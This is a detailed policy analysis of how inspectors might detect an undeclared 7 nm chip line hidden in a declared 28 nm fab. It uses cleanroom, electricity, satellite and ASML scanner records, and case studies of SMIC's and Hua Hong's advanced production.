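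Because the wafers are sealed away, the rest of the room can be dirtier. According to ASHRAE, the chip industry's 2015 roadmap recommended Class 6 where people work and suggested Class 7 might be enough in future. Most newer US fabs still have Class 5 rooms or better, but a 7 nm fab could easily have dirtier aisles than an old fab that moved its wafers in open trays.

The cleanliness class also varies within one building. Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Facility Guidelines* allow anything from Class 10 to Class 100,000 in the fab areas, depending on the process and tools. Those classes, from an older US scale, correspond to about ISO 4 and ISO 8. An inspector who took a particle counter into a declared 28 nm fab would learn how clean each area was, but very little about the node.

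### Temperature, vibration and airborne chemicals

Advanced chips do need tighter control of some other conditions, mostly in lithography. ASHRAE says that fabs have always separated the lithography area from the rest because it is sensitive to vibration, temperature, humidity and chemical vapours. In critical areas, fabs typically hold the temperature to within 0.6–1.1 °C and the relative humidity to within two or three percentage points.

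Those tolerances are far too loose for the overlay that a 7 nm process needs. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a change of 0.6 °C widens a 300 mm wafer by almost 500 nm, while the scanner's overlay budget at 7 nm is 2.5 nm. The scanner therefore has to control the wafer's temperature itself and correct for any remaining expansion, as immersion scanners in 28 nm fabs already do. Tighter control of the room's temperature would make little difference.

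Chemical vapours can spoil photoresist and leave deposits on masks, and the air intakes draw some of them back in from the fab's own exhaust. ASHRAE reports that chemical filters throughout the fab are becoming standard. The owner of a 28 nm fab also has a good reason to install them, because the fab prints its finest layers with 193 nm light and sensitive resists.

An inspector might learn a little more from the pedestals that isolate tools from vibration. Heavy or sensitive tools stand on these instead of the raised floor, and the pedestals are hard to move. An inspector in the subfab could count them and compare the total with the number of declared scanners and electron microscopes. A pedestal without a declared tool could hold one later or might have held one before, but it might also be for an expansion that the owner hasn't started.

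A building that suits 28 nm production with immersion scanners probably also suits a small 7 nm line, though it may lack the height and floor strength that an EUV scanner needs.

### Layout and floor space

In a bay-and-chase fab, walls divide the cleanroom into bays, where people and wafers move, and service corridors called chases, which hold the backs of the machines. Other fabs have one open floor, often called a ballroom, with the machines in long rows. In large automated fabs of either type, vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafer pods.

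An owner could close off part of a bay-and-chase fab without making it look odd. On an open floor, an inspector could see every row of tools but would have trouble telling which product each etcher was working on. In either layout, the track that carries wafer pods could help reveal a hidden line in a separate room, because that line would need track through the wall or people to carry the pods. An inspector could follow each track to its end and ask to see any room it entered. A hidden line that shared the declared line's tools would need no new track.

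According to ASHRAE, the largest memory-chip fabs may have more than 400,000 square feet (about 37,000 m²) of clean area and make more than 200,000 wafers a month. That is roughly 186 m² for every 1,000 monthly wafers. At that density, a fab making 40,000 wafers a month would need about 7,400 m², though this is only a rough estimate.

The hidden line of 3,000 wafers would add about 14% to the fab's work, measured in mask layers. If the fab had no spare capacity and bought 14% more of every tool, it would need about 1,000 m² more floor space. But the existing tools could probably do much of the work, so the owner would need to buy perhaps ten machines, including one or two scanners. Rolin's model fab, which makes 60,000 wafers a month, has several hundred tools. If it has 500, each takes up about 22 m², including its share of the aisles, and ten would need about 220 m².

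| Use of the cleanroom | Approximate area |
| --- | --- |
| 40,000 declared wafers a month | 7,400 m² |
| 3,000 hidden wafers, ten extra tools | 220 m² |
| 3,000 hidden wafers, nothing shared | 1,000 m² |
| Room to add 10,000 declared wafers | 1,900 m² |
| 30,000 hidden wafers, nothing shared | 10,300 m² |

A logic fab may need more space per wafer than a giant memory fab, but that would change all the areas by a similar factor. The size of the small line relative to the expansion space matters more. An owner who built for 50,000 wafers and equipped the fab for 40,000 would have room for the whole small line, even if it shared nothing with the declared line. But as with an empty EUV bay, the owner could declare the space and inspectors could check that it stayed empty.

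The 30,000-wafer line would require more than doubling the cleanroom. An ordinary reserve of floor space would not cover that, so the owner would need another building or have to give up most of the declared production.

### Electricity and water per wafer

Chips from newer nodes take more electricity to make because each wafer goes through more steps. In 2020, imec estimated the increase by multiplying each tool's average power by the time it works on a wafer. By this method, a 2 nm wafer takes 3.46 times as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models*, list imec's figures for the nodes in between. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², which gives:

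| Process | Electricity per cm² | Per wafer | Wafers a month | Average power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 nm | 0.9 kWh | 640 kWh | 40,000 | 35 MW |
| 7 nm without EUV | 1.52 kWh | 1,070 kWh | 3,000 | 4.4 MW |
| 7 nm with EUV | 2.15 kWh | 1,520 kWh | 3,000 | 6.2 MW |

The hidden line would therefore add about 13% to the electricity used to make wafers, or 18% with EUV. A rule of thumb that a 7 nm wafer takes twice as much energy as a mature-node wafer would give 15%.

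The figure for EUV is probably too high for a modern scanner. imec calculated that EUV would use no more electricity than quadruple patterning on critical wiring layers if the scanner printed about 110 wafers an hour, and ASML's current machines are much faster. According to eeNews Europe's *Imec's virtual fab models climate impact of chipmaking processes*, imec's later modelling showed lower emissions at 7 nm with EUV than with complex multi-patterning. But a domestically built scanner with a weak light source might print only 30 wafers an hour, which would eliminate the saving.

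imec's estimates have also changed over time. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonClarity*, found differences of up to 1.45 times between its 2020 and 2023 figures for the carbon footprint of the same nodes. An error of that size in the 7 nm electricity figure alone would put the hidden line's share anywhere from 9% to 18%. On the other hand, slides by Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024), in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, imply about 2,000 kWh for a 3 nm wafer, very close to the 1,940 kWh that follows from the 2020 figures.

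An electricity meter for the whole site would show a smaller percentage increase, because it would also measure air handling, cooling and offices. An older study by EPRI, a US electricity research institute, found that fabs used an average of 1.15 kWh/cm², or about 810 kWh for a wafer of this size. This is close to the 800 kWh per wafer assumed earlier, which gave a total of 44 MW for the whole fab. Much of the supporting equipment runs regardless of what the fab makes. imec's *Inside the cleanroom* explains that cleanrooms typically run around the clock because restarting them every morning would cost too much. If the hidden line used space that the fab was already cooling and filtering, its 4.4 MW would add about 10% to the site's total.

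Water use would provide much the same evidence. Fabs use ultrapure water to rinse wafers after cleaning and polishing, and Gallagher and colleagues show that consumption rises with the number of process steps. imec estimates that a 2 nm wafer needs 2.3 times as much as a 28 nm one. Even if a 7 nm wafer needed that much, the hidden line would add only 17% to the fab's water use, and an estimate based on mask layers gives 14%. The owner could also offset the increase by recycling more water.

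### How much an honest fab varies

An increase of 10–13% would not necessarily be obvious, because the number and type of wafers a fab makes change with demand. A fab that went from 80% to 90% of its capacity would make 12.5% more wafers. Making the 3,000 hidden wafers takes about as much electricity as making 5,100 wafers at 28 nm. The owner could claim to have made that many more 28 nm wafers, although inspectors could then ask who bought them.

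A fab's electricity use also depends on what it makes. TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* measures energy efficiency in mask layers produced per kilowatt-hour, and *Fab Energy Analysis* likewise multiplies silicon area by the number of masks. By imec's figures, a 28 nm wafer with 45 masks takes about 14 kWh per layer, and a 7 nm wafer with 83 masks takes about 13. The difference is too small to reveal the node. A power meter can therefore show roughly how many layers a fab has made, but not whether they came from a few complicated wafers or many simple ones.

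If each declared wafer had six more layers than the inspector assumed, the extra layers would use about as much electricity as the hidden line. An honest fab could easily have that many more, because mask counts at 28 nm vary.

A new fab would be even harder to judge. Chen and colleagues, using TSMC's figures, report that the energy efficiency of its 28 nm process improved 2.6 times within three years of mass production, so the electricity needed for the same output fell by an average of about 27% a year. That is roughly twice the hidden line's share. Hidden production that started during those years would only make the fab seem slow to improve. This kind of check would work better on a mature fab with stable products.

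Inspectors could do much better if they had the owner's monthly wafer starts, the mask count for each product and separate meters for the main groups of tools. They could then calculate the expected consumption and check whether the metered consumption stayed above it, provided someone had checked the declared output.

Outsiders currently have nothing to compare a fab's power reading with. The OECD's *The chip landscape* uses fab databases from the industry association SEMI and the research firm TechInsights, and notes that neither breaks down a fab's capacity by process technology. SEMI lists only one feature size per fab, often the smallest. TechInsights gives a range with rough shares, so the same fab can appear as 40 nm in one database and as 40 to 130 nm in the other.

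Sources can disagree even about which nodes a company offers. When the OECD checked Samsung's contract manufacturing business, the company's website listed 11 logic nodes, while SEMI listed five and TechInsights eight. The OECD also urges caution about data on China, where it thinks actual capacity is probably higher than its estimates. Because the commercial databases couldn't serve as a baseline, a treaty would need its own declarations for each fab and process.

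### The fab from above

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) include satellite imagery among the methods a government can use without the other side's permission. They suggest using visual and thermal images to find undeclared data centres and chip factories. A declared fab's location is already known, so the images would have to reveal a change in what the fab does.

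| Part of the site | What an image can show | What 3,000 hidden wafers would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building shell | Outline, height and dates of extensions | Nothing, if the line fits inside |
| Cooling plant | Number of towers, heat given off | About 4 MW more heat |
| Gas yard | Tanks, pipes and trailers | Slightly more frequent deliveries |
| Substation | Transformers and incoming lines | Probably nothing |
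| Loading area | Trucks and crates during the satellite's pass | A few extra tool deliveries |
| Links between buildings | Bridges, and trenches during construction | A new link, if the line uses two buildings |

Optical images are the most useful kind for checking a fab's shell. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, which is enough to measure the outer walls. Before a visit, an inspector could compare those measurements with the declared floor plan to look for space that the plan left out. Images of the roof would also show the air intakes, but nobody could identify a 14% increase from their size, because honest fabs differ by a factor of two. ASHRAE gives a normal range of 3 to 6 cubic feet of outside air a minute for each square foot of cleanroom.

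An image can also help an agency estimate how much a fab could produce. Wasil and colleagues propose using a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its chip production. If the owner used the whole 40,000-wafer fab for 7 nm production, the same amount of work would yield about 21,700 wafers a month. An upper limit doesn't help rule out 3,000 hidden wafers, but it would let an agency rank a country's fabs by maximum output and visit the largest first.

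The cooling plant and substation are poor evidence of hidden production because engineers design them for more than the average load. The cooling plant must handle the hottest day of the year, and fabs need spare transformers because a power cut can ruin wafers. The extra 4.4 MW would probably fit within those margins. A satellite might photograph a new transformer or cooling tower, but the owner could truthfully say it replaced an old one or improved reliability.

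Thermal images would come closer to measuring the fab's activity, since almost all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. But analysts would have to distinguish about 44 MW from about 48 MW, with the heat spread over roofs, exhausts and cooling towers. At midday, the sun can deliver about 20 MW to a roof of 20,000 m². Night images would avoid that problem, but wind and air temperature would still affect them, and cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water, which barely warms their surfaces. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could also hide heat by pumping it into a large body of water.

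Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they work at night and through cloud. They can show new structures and disturbed ground, but not the machines under a fab's roof. Here they would mainly help avoid gaps in the record of construction. A tunnel between two buildings, for example, would be invisible once covered, but the digging might appear in a series of images.

Links between buildings deserve particular attention because they can connect a declared fab to undeclared tools. Patel and colleagues published a photograph of SMIC's wafer bridge that shows a connection between two buildings, but no photograph can show which wafers cross it. Some links carry only people or pipes. A treaty could require owners to declare every link, and satellite images could then reveal any they left out. Inspectors would have to go inside to see whether a link had rails for wafer pods.

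Satellites could miss deliveries of ordinary tools even more easily than the delivery of an EUV scanner. The toolmaker's shipping records would be a far better way to count new scanners, at least those made abroad.

Repeated satellite images would be most useful against a large hidden line. By imec's figures, making 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would use another 44 MW, doubling the whole site's power use. The owner would have to add a building and a lot of cooling and electrical equipment, and ASHRAE says owners expect a new fab to take 10 to 12 months to build. Monthly images would show the work several times before production began. If the declared capacity stayed at 40,000 wafers, the agency would have a strong reason to demand a visit, although it couldn't tell from the images alone whether the owner was hiding 7 nm production or had failed to declare more 28 nm production.

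The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already compares satellite images with states' declarations and uses them to plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. An agency responsible for fabs could look in satellite images for undeclared buildings, extensions and links, and for sites that had grown much faster than their declared output. But a small production line in an existing cleanroom would cause none of these mismatches, so the agency would also have to visit some fabs whose images matched their declarations.

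## How SMIC's and Hua Hong's advanced production came to light

No agency makes such visits yet, but outsiders have learned about advanced production that Chinese chipmakers had not announced. In 2022, a research firm examined a bitcoin-mining chip and concluded that SMIC had reached 7 nm. In 2024, analysts pointed out a wafer bridge between two SMIC fabs that US export rules treated differently. In 2026, Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was preparing 7 nm production at a fab it advertised as 28 and 22 nm.

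SMIC and Hua Hong broke no treaty declaration, because no treaty requires one. The companies had described their nodes on websites and investor calls, and US rules restricted what suppliers could sell them but did not restrict which chips they could make. The cases are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can find out than of how well a government could hide a production line it had promised not to build.

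### A 7 nm chip in a bitcoin miner

Until 2022, SMIC described its core capability as 14 nm. That July, TechInsights reported that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips to MinerVa Semiconductor, a Chinese company that sells bitcoin-mining hardware.

TechInsights had done a teardown, which means taking a finished chip apart to measure it. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt explained that the teardown revealed the chip's structures, materials and dimensions, and that its features were small enough to count as 7 nm. It could not show which machines had made the chip. Abt also expected SMIC's 7 nm capacity to be very limited because working without EUV is difficult. The teardown could not confirm this, since a single chip doesn't show how many others the fab has made.

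A teardown does not show where the fab is. MinerVa advertised a 7 nm chip on its website without naming the manufacturer. The Taipei Times reported that a person familiar with the matter confirmed TechInsights' account, and that SMIC and MinerVa did not immediately respond to questions.

According to MinerVa's website, mass production began in July 2021, a year before TechInsights published its finding. SMIC had already said on a 2020 earnings call that it was working with clients on processes beyond 14 nm, so anyone tracking its statements could have started looking for such a chip before it went on sale.

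The next discovery was quicker. Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, and five days later Tom's Hardware described its processor as a 7 nm chip from a Chinese fab. A 7 nm wafer spends 80 to 85 days in production, so the first wafers for those phones must have entered the fab no later than early June. Even an immediate teardown comes about three months after production starts, plus the time needed to package the chip and obtain one.

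Unlike a company hiding an advanced line in a mature-node fab, SMIC already made 14 nm chips, which have FinFETs, before it moved to a finer node. The test would be simpler for a company that claimed to make only planar 28 nm chips, because any logic chip it made with fins would contradict the claim.

Linking the chip to the right fab is harder. If a country also has a declared 7 nm fab, its government could say that a suspicious chip came from there. Investigators might be able to refute this if the two processes had different dimensions, but not if the hidden line copied the declared one. They also cannot assume that an advanced chip in a Chinese product came from a Chinese fab. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese companies.

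A government could try to keep the chips from investigators by using them only in its own data centres. But even a small hidden line could make hundreds of thousands of chips a year, and investigators would need only one, along with some evidence of where it came from.

### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

SMIC's 7 nm chips raised the question of whose tools had made them. In 2020, the Commerce Department had put SMIC on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. According to McCaul's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), the strictest terms covered only tools "uniquely capable" of producing chips at 10 nm and below. Very few of the tools on a 7 nm line meet that description.

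By October 2024, the US was blocking most equipment for SMIC's advanced fab but not for the company's other fabs. That month, Patel and colleagues published a photograph of the bridge between two buildings and wrote that it made them "effectively one fab". The photograph can show only part of what they described.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| An enclosed link joins two SMIC buildings | Photograph |
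| The link has an automated track for wafers | Statement by Patel and colleagues |
| US rules treated the buildings differently | US export policy |
| The less restricted building ran only mature processes | The stated purpose of its imports |
| Advanced wafers used tools in that building | Inference |

The inference is plausible because an automated bridge is expensive, and a company is unlikely to build one without wafers to send across it. But the wafers could be 28 nm ones going to spare tools in the advanced building, which would not give the advanced line any tools it was barred from buying. Telling the two apart would require the transport records or the routes of individual wafers.

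McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took up the case in a letter to the head of BIS a week after the article appeared. He identified the restricted fab as SMIC South and complained that BIS could refuse it a tool while licensing the same tool for the building next door. Patel and colleagues had described the second building as "free to import", whereas in McCaul's version it needed a licence. The difference may have been small in practice, since his committee had found that over one six-month period BIS approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC and refused fewer than 1% of applications.

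The letter's only source for the bridge is the SemiAnalysis article, so it does not corroborate that claim. McCaul also called SMIC South's 7 nm production a "smoking gun" for export violations, reasoning that the fab could not have made the chips if suppliers had followed their licences. This overstates the evidence, because a teardown cannot identify the tools used, and SMIC could have used machines it bought before the restrictions or from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. McCaul himself suspected that BIS had approved enough licences for SMIC to build up a stockpile.

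SMIC does not appear to have publicly answered the claim about the bridge. In 2020 it responded to allegations of military ties by saying it worked "solely for civilian and commercial end-users and end-uses", as reported in Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*. SMIC could share tools between buildings without contradicting that statement.

Later evidence makes diversion to SMIC more believable but does not show that it happened over the bridge. In September 2025, the US added two Chinese firms to the Entity List for acquiring equipment for already-listed SMIC companies in Beijing, according to The Express Tribune. That equipment went through intermediaries to different fabs. Greg Allen, a researcher on US chip controls, told ChinaTalk that the memory maker CXMT also had wafer bridges, which joined its advanced fabs to buildings it described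 as making "20-nanometer chips". If he is right, SMIC's arrangement was not unique, but his remark does not establish what either company moved across its bridges.

Patel and colleagues do not say when SMIC built the bridge, so it is also unclear how late the discovery was. Archived satellite images could probably narrow down the date. An agency that checked each site regularly could have asked about the bridge during construction.

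The US changed its rules about five weeks after the article, although McCaul's letter indicates an update was already under discussion. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) explains that exporters must now treat a physical connection to an advanced fab as a warning sign. The two buildings count as one facility unless BIS resolves the doubt in an advisory opinion. BIS therefore no longer has to prove that wafers cross a bridge between two buildings before restricting both. A treaty could adopt the same presumption, which would give inspectors a reason to enter both buildings.

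### Unlisted firms next door

Patel and colleagues also used satellite images to find unrestricted companies building next to restricted ones. They pointed to Pengjin, the start-up across the street from PXW, and to a new Shenzhen Pensun fab next to one of SMIC's.

The images show that the sites are close together and that construction was under way. The claim that Huawei controls several of these companies is based on a corporate family tree that Patel and colleagues call incomplete. They offer no direct evidence that tools or wafers moved between the neighbouring sites. Chip factories also have ordinary reasons to cluster, such as a reliable power supply and nearby gas suppliers.

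This is weaker evidence than a bridge. More satellite images would probably not strengthen it much, since a truck could move a tool across the street in an hour. Inspectors could learn more by comparing the serial numbers of tools delivered to the unlisted company with those of the machines in its cleanroom.

In December 2024, the US added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Most were connected with chipmaking equipment, but some were suppliers and shell companies that might pass goods to Huawei or SMIC, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). An export regulator can act on that kind of risk, but a treaty body would need more than that to accuse a member state of a violation.

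### Hua Hong's Fab 6

Fab 6 in Shanghai is the closest known parallel to a hidden line in a mature fab. It belongs to Huali Microelectronics, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, and the company's website lists it as making 28 and 22 nm logic chips. On 16 March 2026, Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process, in an article that Business Standard republished as *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*.

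All the sources were anonymous, and the number behind each claim varied:

| Claim | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant | four |
| Huawei collaborated on the technology | three |
| Huali planned a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026 | two |
| Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, was using the line for prototypes | one |
| Development at Fab 6 began in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers | one other source |

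The general claim is therefore better supported than the details, including the claim that the work took place in Fab 6. Reuters could not establish how Huali had achieved the process, how efficient it was or which major suppliers had provided equipment. Hua Hong, Huali and Huawei did not respond.

There had been some public signs of an upgrade. In December 2025, Huali's sister company Hua Hong Semiconductor announced that it would buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for research and better technology there. The plan was consistent with a move to 7 nm, but also with many smaller improvements.

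About five weeks after the Reuters report, the Commerce Department ordered several US toolmakers to stop some shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. The toolmakers were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. A second Reuters report, carried by Newsmax, identified the facilities as Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Fab 8a does not appear on the company's website and may still be under construction. US officials believed the two facilities might make China's most sophisticated chips.

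The letters partly support the original report, since they also single out Fab 6. They are not fully independent confirmation, because the officials could have been reacting partly to the press and have not published their evidence. But Reuters had not mentioned 8a in March, which suggests that the officials had their own information.

Until then, Hua Hong had largely escaped US restrictions. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions in April. It also says Reuters had found a "capacity to produce" 7 nm chips, which overstates the March report, where Reuters described a process in development and a production target for the end of the year.

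The letters may not have stopped the work. They could not remove tools that Fab 6 already had, and Hua Hong might replace the blocked shipments with Chinese or other foreign equipment. In The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*, McGuire warned that the letters would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

In November 2026, BIS tightened its rules for contract chipmakers, and Biren responded that it had replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chinese suppliers now manufacture and package Biren's chips, but does not name them. They could include Huali, SMIC or both. In late November, it was still unclear whether Fab 6 had started volume production. A teardown of a recent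 Biren chip might help show who made it, if investigators could distinguish Huali's process from SMIC's.

If the owner of Fab 6 had declared it a 28 nm fab under a treaty, a few experimental 7 nm wafers might or might not count as a violation, depending on whether the treaty covered development as well as production. If it covered only production, inspectors would have to wait until the line was nearly ready, even if someone had told them about it a year earlier.

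### How the evidence compares

| | SMIC's 7 nm chip | SMIC's linked fabs | Hua Hong's Fab 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public claim | 14 nm | Mature processes in one building | 28 and 22 nm |
| Finding | 7 nm chips on sale | Bridge to a restricted fab | 7 nm development |
| Main evidence | Teardown | Photograph | Anonymous sources |
| Delay | About a year after mass production began | Unknown | About 3 to 14 months after development began |
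| Still unproven | Which tools made the chip | Whether the fabs shared tools | Whether volume production followed |

The teardown is the strongest evidence because another laboratory could buy the same miner and repeat the measurements. The anonymous sources were more useful as a warning, because they described a particular plant, its customers and its planned output before Huali had reached volume production, when there may have been no finished product to buy.

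They also reported work on a scale of a few thousand wafers a month, which physical checks could easily miss because it is about the size of the small hidden line in the earlier examples.

However, people close to a project can be wrong about its progress or have an interest in exaggerating it. For example, Hua Hong was raising money for Huali, and Chinese chip designers were looking for an alternative to TSMC. An agency that received such a tip would still need to confirm it by examining a finished chip or visiting the fab.

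These cases probably make detection look easier than it would be against a determined state. MinerVa advertised its chip, SMIC discussed its research with investors, and Huali seems to have had an outside customer testing designs. A government that had signed an agreement could forbid all of that. Similar projects may also have gone undiscovered, so the three known cases don't show what share outsiders find.

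However, the outsiders had no right to enter a fab, interview its staff or demand its records. With those rights, an agency might have confirmed the work at Fab 6 while it was still in development. The time saved could matter a great deal. The teardown came roughly a year after MinerVa's mass production began, and by the earlier estimate, a line starting 3,000 wafers a month could make at least 430,000 working dies in a year.

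## What toolmakers' records can show

ASML's engineers regularly work on the machines that a hidden line would need, inside Chinese fabs that no outside inspector has a right to enter. An agency could therefore ask ASML where each scanner is and how its owner uses it. ASML can probably say where most of its scanners are, but it is much less clear whether it knows which chips they print.

### How many immersion scanners China has

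In September 2026, the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), the think tank that Nick Brown co-founded, published *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage*. Brown and his co-author, Saif Khan, estimate that Chinese-owned chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. A Singapore newspaper article, Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, gives the breakdown:

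| Models | Scanners imported |
| --- | --- |
| NXT:1980 series | about 270 |
| Newer, more accurate models | 28 |
| Older models | about 45 |

CTS calls the largest group "NXT:1980i". ASML never made a scanner with exactly that name, as Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* points out, so the group probably combines the 1980Di and 1980Fi. Both articles include the 2050i among the newer models, but Lianhe Zaobao lists the 2100i as the other model and Tom's Hardware lists the 2000i. Either way, an agency should locate the 28 newer scanners first, because a 28 nm fab has little use for their accuracy.

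The total counts imports rather than working machines. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the total leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China and does not subtract scanners that owners have retired or re-exported. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts, and that it is unclear how many of the more advanced scanners still run.

The yearly figures look plausible. CTS estimates that Chinese fabs bought about 90 scanners of the 1980 series in 2024 and 89 in 2025. ASML sold 129 and 131 immersion scanners worldwide in those years, so China would have taken roughly 70% of them. The American Enterprise Institute also estimated about 90 for 2024 by applying a Chinese share of 70% to ASML's 129, but its estimate adds little support if CTS started from the same share.

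Chinese customs data provide a more independent but rough check. Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* reports that China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines in November 2023 for $762.7 million, or about $48 million each. Brown told ChinaTalk that immersion scanners cost $60–80 million, so the customs total probably includes cheaper dry machines and can't confirm how many immersion scanners arrived.

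CTS estimates that more than half of the 343 scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025, and some may still be in storage. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. An agency would have to find the stored scanners too, because an owner could later install one in a different fab.

### What ASML says it knows

ASML clearly keeps track of its machines after selling them. It states that almost every lithography system it has ever shipped is still in use at a customer's fab, and that it has around 10,000 customer support employees. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles one of them, an engineer in Arizona who maintains EUV scanners and deals with the fabs that own them. Around the end of 2023, ASML's president for China, Shen Bo, said that about 1,400 of the company's lithography and measurement machines were installed there, according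 to TechPowerUp. ASML could hardly give that figure without a list of its machines, but the figure is too broad to check the estimate of 343.

In 2024, ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, told Reuters that export rules barred the company from using American parts to service a limited number of systems in China. "Anything else that we have sold, we can install and service," he added, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

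None of these statements covers which data a scanner sends to ASML, how long ASML keeps it, or whether ASML can restrict a scanner after delivery. Sources outside the company make stronger claims. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, argues that ASML's lead in EUV depends partly on data from three decades of high-volume production, and @lithos_graphein's claim concerns data that even the fabs cannot see. If these claims are right, ASML collects a lot of operating data. But engineers can use data on vibration or lens heating to improve a scanner without learning which chip it was printing.

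The table lists the records that ASML might have and the reasons for thinking so.

| Record | What a verifier could learn | Reason to think ASML has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery address | The scanner's first site | ASML ships the machine |
| Installation report | The building and start date | Wennink said ASML may install machines in China |
| Options and upgrades | Speed and overlay when last changed | ASML sells them, but other firms may also upgrade scanners |
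| Service visits | Whether the scanner is still there and working | The American Enterprise Institute says ASML often does maintenance on site |
| Spare parts | Roughly how hard the fab uses the scanner | ASML supplies parts with its service |
| Machine data | Possibly the number of exposures and the settings | @lithos_graphein's claim, which the ASML statements above do not address |

ASML also has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. China accounted for 23% of its system sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. ASML might therefore be reluctant to volunteer suspicions about a buyer, though this is no evidence that it would falsify a record. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that ASML had sold equipment to a Chinese firm with military ties, ASML replied that the technology was too old to make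 the most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*. A treaty could avoid relying on ASML's judgement by requiring it to hand over the same records for every customer.

### Comparing deliveries with declared output

An agency could start by comparing the number of scanners ASML has delivered to a fab with the number the fab's declared output requires. In the earlier example, the declared output needed three immersion scanners and the hidden line needed one or two more. If ASML had delivered five to that fab, the agency would have a reason to ask questions, but not proof of a hidden line.

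By CTS's figures, the surplus could be slightly larger. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Brown and Khan estimate that one 1980-series scanner in a well-equipped Chinese fab could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators a year. At a 20% yield, the hidden line would make about 650,000 dies of 600 mm² a year, enough for 325,000 accelerators, since each 910C contains two logic dies. Making that many dies could take up to three scanners by CTS's estimate.

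Records of how the scanners are used would be much better evidence than the number of scanners. If each scanner reported its exposures to ASML, an agency could see the 26% that the hidden line adds to the fab's immersion work. The agency could also look for wafers on which the scanner had measured far more alignment marks than a 28 nm layer needs.

Orders for spare parts might provide a rough substitute if ASML does not receive exposure counts. Parts of a scanner's light source wear out as it fires, so a fab that prints 26% more should replace them more often. The American Enterprise Institute notes that Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, makes light sources for these machines. The orders Cymer receives might therefore show the change. But a few more immersion layers in the declared process would have the same effect, so the agency would need to know that process to interpret the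 orders.

An agency could also use ASML's list to look for missing scanners. It would have to account for every machine delivered to the country, whether the owner had installed, stored, scrapped or exported it. Inspectors would need to match serial numbers one by one rather than compare totals, because an error of 1% in 343 is three or four scanners, more than the hidden line needs in most of these estimates. The published figures already contain an error of about that size. Tom's Hardware gives a total of 296 advanced scanners, but its figures for the individual models add up to 298.

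In June 2026, US officials told ASML that they suspected one of its EUV scanners had reached China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Chen (2026) in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*. ASML denied it, and by late July nobody had published supporting evidence, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. The paper also considers the possibility that only components or major subsystems reached China. ASML could answer the suspicion about a complete machine by showing a trusted body where each EUV scanner is and when ASML engineers last worked on it. Accounting for every part would be harder.

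### Scanners and upgrades that ASML might miss

Used scanners are the most obvious gap in toolmakers' records. Tom's Hardware describes the 1980Di as readily available second-hand. ASML normally records the original sale, but it may not hear about a resale unless the new owner asks for service. A foreign-owned fab in China could also sell a scanner to a Chinese company without the machine crossing a border, so customs would have no record of the sale. Inspectors could cover this gap by requiring owners to report every sale and checking the serial numbers of the scanners in each fab.

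Owners can also move scanners without selling them. Brown and Khan warn that a chipmaker could transfer a whole scanner, or its key parts, from a mature fab to a restricted one. If ASML does the six-monthly maintenance, its engineers should notice a missing scanner on their next visit, but they may not notice a missing spare part. Brown and Khan also consider an owner moving half-finished wafers instead. That would make the declaration false without making ASML's records wrong, so inspectors would have to examine the wafers' routes.

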